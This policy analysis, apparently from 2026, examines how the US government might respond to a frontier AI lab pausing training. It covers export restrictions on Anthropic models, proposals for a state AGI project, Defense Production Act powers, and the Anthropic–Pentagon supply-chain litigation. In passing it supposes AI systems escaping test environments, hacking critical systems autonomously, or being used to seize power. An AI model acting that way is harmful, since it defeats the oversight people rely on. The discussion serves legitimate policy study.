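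Officials did not want Fable 5 off the market for long. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible". On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

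By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide computing power for the government's own tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

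The restriction worked against one of the security aims that officials shared with Anthropic. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under Biden, said many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defenses. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports her view that the halt would cut that work short.

In this episode, officials used compulsory powers over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, so they might react at least as strongly if a developer announced that its unreleased model was too dangerous to finish. They might then scrutinize the models the developer was still selling. The developer could reduce that risk by explaining in advance how those models differ from the unfinished one.

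### The August framework

The government finished its framework for reviewing new models at the start of August, and on August 4 officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Participation in the framework was voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the details. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

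Secrecy matters for a pause because outsiders could not tell what the reviewers had been told or had concluded. If a company showed the government an alarming model and then paused, the public might hear only the company's account. The officials who had seen the evidence could confirm that account or stay silent, and a rival could keep calling the pause a publicity stunt.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for a more predictable process. After the government had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases, based on clear rules and technical evidence.

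### The split among Trump's supporters

The restrictions divided people who had backed Trump's AI policy. Sacks thought they endangered the American lead. According to Kahn's account of reporting by Politico, he had already told Trump in May that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice, and that a later administration might easily make it compulsory. Two security evaluations reported by Axios support his position, because they found that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, delaying American releases would provide less protection and have greater drawbacks.

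Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators also worried about competition, writing in August that unpredictable restrictions would give customers a reason to move to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of CSET partly disagreed in an interview for *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). He thought businesses chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt, but agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse.

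Other Trump supporters wanted the government to go further. In May, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists signed an open letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also reports that in a poll of Republican voters, 79 percent favored government safety tests before release and 87 percent favored letting the government block models that threaten national security.

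The poll was released by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Kahn does not name the company that conducted it. The 87 percent figure probably overstates how much restraint Republicans want, since few voters would defend releasing something already described as a national security threat. Neither figure measures what Republicans would think of a company that stopped training while China continued. Still, the poll and the letter suggest that a Republican official could defend a cautious company without losing the party's voters, even if some of the party's donors objected.

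### Wanting a model held back, and wanting it built

The government's steps in 2026 restricted who could use finished models, but none required a company to stop training. Several gave the government earlier or better access.

| Step | Who had to wait or lost access | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April | The public | Use of the model by the NSA |
| Testing agreements, May | Nobody | Tests before release, sometimes without safeguards |
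| Executive order, June 2 | Trusted partners, for up to 30 days, if the developer volunteers | First access and a say in who comes next |
| Memorandum, June 5 | Nobody | Faster adoption of the newest models |
| Export restriction, June 12 | Foreign nationals by order, everyone in practice | Promises of earlier access and more testing |

The restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees came closest to interfering with development, because a company would struggle to improve a model that some of its researchers weren't allowed to use. Lutnick dropped this restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

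A security agency can want a dangerous model built but kept from almost everyone else. The NSA could use a model like Mythos to find flaws in its own systems, and it would clearly want to know what such a model could do for an enemy. A pause would deny the model to both the agency and attackers, but attackers might get something similar later unless competitors stopped too. Officials who welcomed the decision to withhold Mythos might therefore be disappointed by a decision not to build its successor.

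Security officials would have better reason to support a pause if the danger arose during training, for example if a model kept breaking out of its test environment. Restricting the model's release would not help in that case, and an agency could not safely use the model either.

Even officials who believed the warning would have limited means of stopping the company's rivals. They could ask for tests, and after the events of June they might persuade a rival to delay a release, which would limit how many customers it could win. OpenAI did not make GPT-5.6 generally available until July 9, about two weeks after the limited preview. But it could keep training its next model in the meantime, so a similar delay would protect a paused company's sales more than its place at the frontier.

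## The view that a pause would hasten a government-run project

Officials who believed the company's warning but could not make its rivals stop might conclude that the government should develop AI itself, particularly if they thought AI would decide which country is strongest. By pausing, the company would tell them that its model is powerful enough to alarm the people who built it, and would remind them that a private firm can choose to stop.

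The best-known proposals for a government-run project are mostly about spying, competition with China and who should command a very powerful weapon. They do not depend on any company pausing, so the view that a pause would hasten a state takeover is an inference, and a somewhat weak one.

### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with cloud companies under defense contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not think the government would have to seize any company. He also expected a few hundred core researchers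 to move to a secure site and Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner thought the threat of spying was enough to require a government-run project, because a private company probably could not protect its models from an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. He also objected to leaving a chief executive in sole command of what would at first be the most powerful military weapon. Competing labs might want to use some of their lead over China for safety work, but they would have to coordinate to do it.

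He expected officials to change their minds after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or after they found Chinese spies in the labs. A pause could have a similar effect if the company showed officials what had alarmed it, but probably not if it announced the pause without evidence.

His forecast has been fairly accurate about officials' mood and less accurate about their actions. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and many officials did become more worried in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. But they responded with voluntary tests and temporary restrictions, and the leading labs remain separate. This does not refute him, since he expected the government to act late. He pointed out that after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico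 Fermi received only $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort did not start until December 1941.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary*, sent to Congress in November 2024, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. According to MeriTalk, this was the top recommendation of 32. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation.

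Despite the name, private companies would have done most of the building. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. A company that had paused would not get those contracts, so the plan is closer to redirecting support than to a state takeover.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument more bluntly. It describes all the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies inside them. This suggests that a pause could lead more directly to state control. A company that stopped partway through training would still have the unfinished model on its servers. If officials believed both that the model was dangerous and that spies could reach it, they might insist on moving it to a government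 facility. They could then decide to finish training it.

### The case against

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that other countries would not wait for an American state project to succeed. They think China would see the project as a bid for permanent dominance, and would also fear that the Americans might lose control of it. Either concern could lead China to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as attacks on data centers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

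In a shorter version of the argument, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks adds practical objections. Satellites could easily find the project's data centers. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project's secrets from the most capable spies would also take time and money away from AI development.

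One reader of that post doubted that sabotage would work for long, because cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks and the United States has dozens of large data-center campuses. This objection is reasonable for the industry as it is now, but weaker for a state project that gathers the best chips and researchers in a few places.

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not think a pause would work either. They expect armed forces to want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would lead a company to pause, so they think the pause would not change what governments want from AI.

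*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues instead that governments usually buy militarily useful technologies rather than take them over. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but private firms make most of these, and the government is often not the largest customer. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. So far the American government has treated AI much more like computers than like nuclear weapons, and a pause by one of several suppliers would give it little reason to change that.

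### What the Defense Production Act allows

A president who wanted more control would probably start with the Defense Production Act, most of which lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. The Act works mainly through contracts. An agency such as the Pentagon places a "rated" order for something it considers necessary for national defense. A company able to fill the order generally must accept it and put it ahead of other customers' orders. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

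The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which for AI would mainly mean chips and data centers. The bar is higher for controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply.

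*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government could use these powers to create a state project without formal nationalization. The government would compel companies to accept its contracts and would take up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model.

The government would find it much harder to make a company train a model it had stopped training. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can generally reject a rated order for something it does not supply. Frontier developers sell access to finished models, so an agency could probably demand more access. But the next model does not exist yet, and the company may never have promised it to anyone. The government might argue that the new model was only an upgrade to an existing product. The company could reply that it could not fill the order because it did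 not know how to make the model safely. Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic did not settle the question, because that dispute was over the terms for using existing models.

Winning in court might not help the government much. Researchers who thought the work was dangerous could resign, and officials would struggle to tell whether those who stayed were working slowly on purpose.

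Officials would find it easier to redirect the chips. A company that stops training has less immediate need for its largest clusters, though it could use them to serve customers or study safety. If officials gave that capacity to a rival or a state project, the pause would have freed computing power for someone else to continue training.

Seizing the whole company would be harder still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. A military draft law from 1948 still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but Congress wrote it with physical goods in mind. A president who wanted to nationalize an AI company would almost certainly need a new law.

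### Control without a takeover

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 Cairo Review essay, predicts "soft nationalization", in which the labs stay private while officials gain control in stages. Officials would first require information from the labs. Later they might require permission for some training runs and releases, and then tie the labs to classified work and government-supplied hardware. Formal nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The essay mentions a draft bill by Senator Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but treats it as contingency planning.

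Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading labs in June 2026, and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give officials a financial interest in a lab's growth, and so another reason to dislike a pause, though it would not let the government order the lab to train a model.

Officials embedded in a company could confirm that it had stopped training. They would also learn enough about the unfinished model that they could help another developer continue the work, unless the company had negotiated limits on what they could pass on.

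An exclusive contract would require a company to sell its best models only to the government. The company would lose most of its customers, so officials would have to offer it a great deal of money, or scarce chips and electricity. A rival might accept that offer more readily than a company that had just paused for safety reasons.

| Measure | Does the company have to agree? | Could it restart the paused training? |
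|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | No | No |
| Embedded officials | Yes, unless a law requires them | No |
| Minority equity stake | Usually | No, though officials could press for it |
| Exclusive contract | Yes | Only if the company agreed to build a new model |
| Rated order | No | Doubtful for a model that does not exist |
| Allocation of chips | No | Not at the company, but perhaps elsewhere |
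| Takeover | No, but it would probably need a new law | Yes, if enough researchers stayed |

### Programs that might grow into a state project

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, comparing it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem. The order itself provided no new money.

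The Genesis Mission is a long way from building a frontier model. The department wants AI for fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and it relies on the companies that a state project would replace. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its computing plans are large for science but not for frontier AI. Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while xAI already had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis in 2025. The department's main advantages are its secure sites, cleared staff and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

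The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is further from a government-run project, despite its name. Days earlier he had signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of 'Super Intelligence Task Force'*. The Force is therefore an AI task force named in the new vocabulary.

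Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for it. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027.

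Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He described its job as coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead and announced no laboratory or chips for it. It could recommend a state project but could not run one in its present form. Clayton seemed to have regulation in mind, since he expected oversight to develop through discussion and cited the risk models that financial firms had worked out with their regulators. But he also said that "the risk of not being first is high", so he might not sympathize with a company that had paused.

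The security memorandum of June 2026 may matter more in practice. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the memorandum's plans for high-security AI computing facilities and a dedicated test range. A state project would need secure data centers, and already having some would save time. For now, though, the government plans to be a customer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states a policy of adapting the best commercial and open-source technology, and CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* notes that agencies must be able to take on models from several vendors. The memorandum also has a classified annex, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, so outsiders cannot rule out more ambitious plans.

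### Whether a pause makes a takeover more likely

The Cairo Review essay names four developments that could push Washington toward tighter control:

- A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe.
- Officials learn about a major training run or a jump in capability too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
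- China makes a breakthrough, or combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

A pause could bring about the first of these, since the company would be admitting that its work was unsafe. If the armed forces relied on that company's models, a pause could also make that dependence more worrying. But continued private progress would make every item on the list more likely over time, even if no company paused. The events of 2026 fit this, because new capabilities and security incidents drew officials further into the labs' affairs.

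If one company paused, the government could also buy from its rivals, which would be cheaper than running its own project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, more than 20 times as much. Officials would have little reason to match even part of that spending while other companies were building similar models with private money. The prediction of a state project is therefore partly at odds with the prediction that support would move to rivals. If rivals are close behind, moving support to them is the easier response.

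A state project becomes more plausible if the company that stops is far ahead, because no rival could soon replace it, or if all the leading companies stop together without the government's agreement, because officials who wanted the technology would have nobody left to buy it from. The US government founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, when some officials thought the first was too slow on the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were already a state monopoly.

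A pause by one company alone would therefore probably raise the chance of a government takeover only slightly. Most of the increase would come from the evidence of danger the company showed officials, and a security incident at a company that had not paused could have the same effect.

### Whether a state project would be faster

The earlier example, in which the leading company is 12 months from a dangerous capability and its closest rival is 15 months away, can show what a takeover would have to achieve. Suppose that the government takes over the leader's work on the day of the pause, needs 6 months to organize the project, and then works *k* times as fast as the company did because it has more chips. It would finish in month

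6 + 12 / *k*

The project beats the rival's 15 months only if *k* is more than 12 / 9, or about 1.33. If organizing the project takes a year, *k* must be more than 12 / 3, or 4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly delays at the start would cancel out the benefit of extra chips.

The government might also absorb the rival and stop its work during the reorganization. If reorganizing took 6 months and brought no gain in speed, the project would finish in month 18, three months later than the rival would have finished alone. A takeover meant to speed the country up would therefore slow it down. In the same example, the best Chinese company could also finish in month 18.

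Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it unclear whether a single project would be faster than several. Pooling chips would speed up the work, but more bureaucracy and less competition between teams with different ideas would slow it. China might also respond by centralizing its own work, in which case the American lead might not grow at all.

### Whether it would be safer

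One argument for a single project is that every separate attempt to build very powerful AI is another chance for something to go badly wrong. If four companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A single state project would then be safer even if its own risk were twice as high as each company's. But the companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes, so their risks are not independent and the figure of 34 percent is too high. The argument also assumes that the government would stop everyone else. If a state project joined the existing companies instead of replacing them, it would add a fifth attempt.

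Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing between American companies, though regulation could also reduce it to some extent. A larger lead over China would also give the project more time to stop and fix problems. But if politicians had created the project to beat China, they might find it harder to slow down when that mattered most. This is a serious problem for a company that hoped its pause would lead to a longer one. Aschenbrenner, who favors a state project, imagines its leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety results, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the model. He was not confident that they would handle the decision well.

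A single project could also be either more or less secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would attract more determined attacks.

Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. Competing developers have the expertise to notice misconduct at another lab and a motive to expose it, and a single project closely tied to the president would face no such check. This could make it easier for a small group to use the AI to seize power. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain about this and thinks a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several.

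It also suggests a compromise that would suit a company worried about its rivals. Several companies would remain, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That would extend one company's caution to the others without creating a state monopoly. Given the limits of Trump's June order, officials would probably have to ask Congress for such a system.

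## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and within hours of the deadline OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. This is the closest recent case of US government work moving from a developer that held back to its rivals, although Anthropic wanted to keep two usage limits on a product the military already had and had not paused anything. Emails, memoranda and sworn statements made public through two lawsuits show, almost day by day, what officials did and the reasons they gave.

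### Friction over safety in 2025

Some of Trump's advisers had disliked Anthropic for months. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that Sacks and Kratsios supported. In September, White House officials complained that Anthropic would not let contractors working for federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. In October, Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, saying it was spreading fear about AI and was largely to blame for state rules that hurt start-ups.

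Anthropic still kept its government business. Judge Rita Lin describes the relationship in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling in one of the two lawsuits. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar awards. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

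Anthropic won its July agreement a month after Amodei opposed a measure that the president's technology advisers wanted, and it still had the agreement after Sacks attacked the company in the fall. Its safety advocacy had annoyed officials, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that the company had lost a contract because of it.

### The demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the military was using Claude.

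In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

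Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and Anthropic worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The argument about weapons resembles one a company might give for a safety pause, because Anthropic had judged its own model unfit for something an important customer wanted.

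In February, Anthropic's competitor xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work while Anthropic was still negotiating. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

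*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. The contradiction suggests that Hegseth was less sure of his other vendors than he sounded. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and replacing them would take work. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (Duffy) quotes a senior defense official who told Axios more than a week before the deadline that disentangling Claude would be very painful. The official added that "we are going to make sure they pay a price" for it.

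### February 27

Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave some agencies, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months while the department moved to what he called "a better and more patriotic service".

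OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that night. It covered classified systems, where Anthropic had been ahead. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, reports that Altman said it contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. But OpenAI had also agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for "any lawful purpose", and Kahn found it unclear how both could be true. He suggests that the contract may only refer to existing law on surveillance and existing military policy on human judgment in the use of force. In that case, the Pentagon could weaken the limit on weapons by rewriting its policy.

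OpenAI relied more on technical controls than Anthropic had. It would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. It also listed a third forbidden use, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Duffy points out that OpenAI's only real way to enforce these terms is to end the contract if the government breaks them, an option Anthropic had assumed it had too.

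Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over who would decide which uses were allowed. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI accepted the government's wording and tried to protect its limits in other ways. That made OpenAI an attractive substitute, since officials got a comparable model with the contract wording they wanted.

Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before he signed with the Pentagon, and many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing Amodei. OpenAI took the work anyway, though Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief on Anthropic's side. A company that paused could likewise expect rival firms to compete with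 it even while people at those firms sympathized.

Civilian agencies cut Anthropic off within days, although the dispute was over military uses. According to Lin's order, GSA immediately suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office immediately blocked access to it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the Treasury followed on Monday. The government's briefs cited one earlier problem at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix this.

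After this episode, there is less reason to hope that agencies would respond to a pause in different ways. They might if the White House left the matter to them, but a single post by the president made most of them act alike for a month. By April they were acting independently again, as several sought access to Mythos.

### Two laws and two designations

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly to stop hostile states from hiding sabotage in equipment the government buys. Anthropic is the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon designated it twice, under different laws, which has caused most of the legal confusion since then.

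The older law, section 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before using it, the defense secretary must consult the relevant officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose wider definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The government normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the decision. Duffy found one earlier public use of the law, in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. That order applied only to contracts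 with the intelligence agencies.

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that the company insisted on limits beyond those in the law, wanted a role in approving operations, and had dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

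His last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify this as the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

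The concern behind the memorandum is reasonable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that armed forces face "operational uncertainty" if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, and it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from using Claude in their private business.

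### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's wider ban. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Her ruling depends partly on how the technology works. A version of Claude that the Pentagon has installed does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. In mid-March, Michael had warned in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. He dropped that claim a week later, and the government's lawyers came to rely instead on the risk that Anthropic would deliberately corrupt a future version.

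Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. Some of her best evidence was officials' own behavior, which did not fit well with a real fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government had also gone on to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

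The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also thought it made little difference that Anthropic had no remote off-switch, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that are never updated.

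Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
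| Latest ruling | Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 |
| What is still open | The government's appeal against the March injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic therefore remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law. But Lin's order bars the government from enforcing Trump's directive to the other agencies, and she also struck down Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

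On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar requests the court turned down.

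### Why the Pentagon acted

The two courts also disagree about the Pentagon's motive, which matters more for a pause than the wording of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for its views on regulation. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized them in public.

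If the majority is right, a company that paused would be fairly safe, because it could stop training without refusing any term in its contracts. In Lin's view, however, the public warning could make a pause risky even for a company that gave the Pentagon everything it had promised, particularly if the company also criticized the government for ignoring the problem.

There is probably some truth in both accounts. Anthropic had argued for AI regulation for years without losing its defense work, and lost it only after refusing the clause, which supports the majority. But the refusal does not explain why the response was so severe. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could "just not buy it" if Claude did not meet its needs. Amodei had offered to help with that. Michael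 himself wrote that the problem had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation", and he listed the company's behavior in the press among the things that made it worse.

### How long the switch took

The Pentagon took hours to sign a new supplier but about seven months to replace Claude. Duffy writes that within a few hours of Hegseth's announcement, American forces were bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Lin's injunction did not stop the removal, because it left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means.

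The Pentagon also reached agreements that spring with a wider group of companies for work on its classified networks. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Some offices tried to move faster than the rest. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on a leaked memo, reports that the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1.

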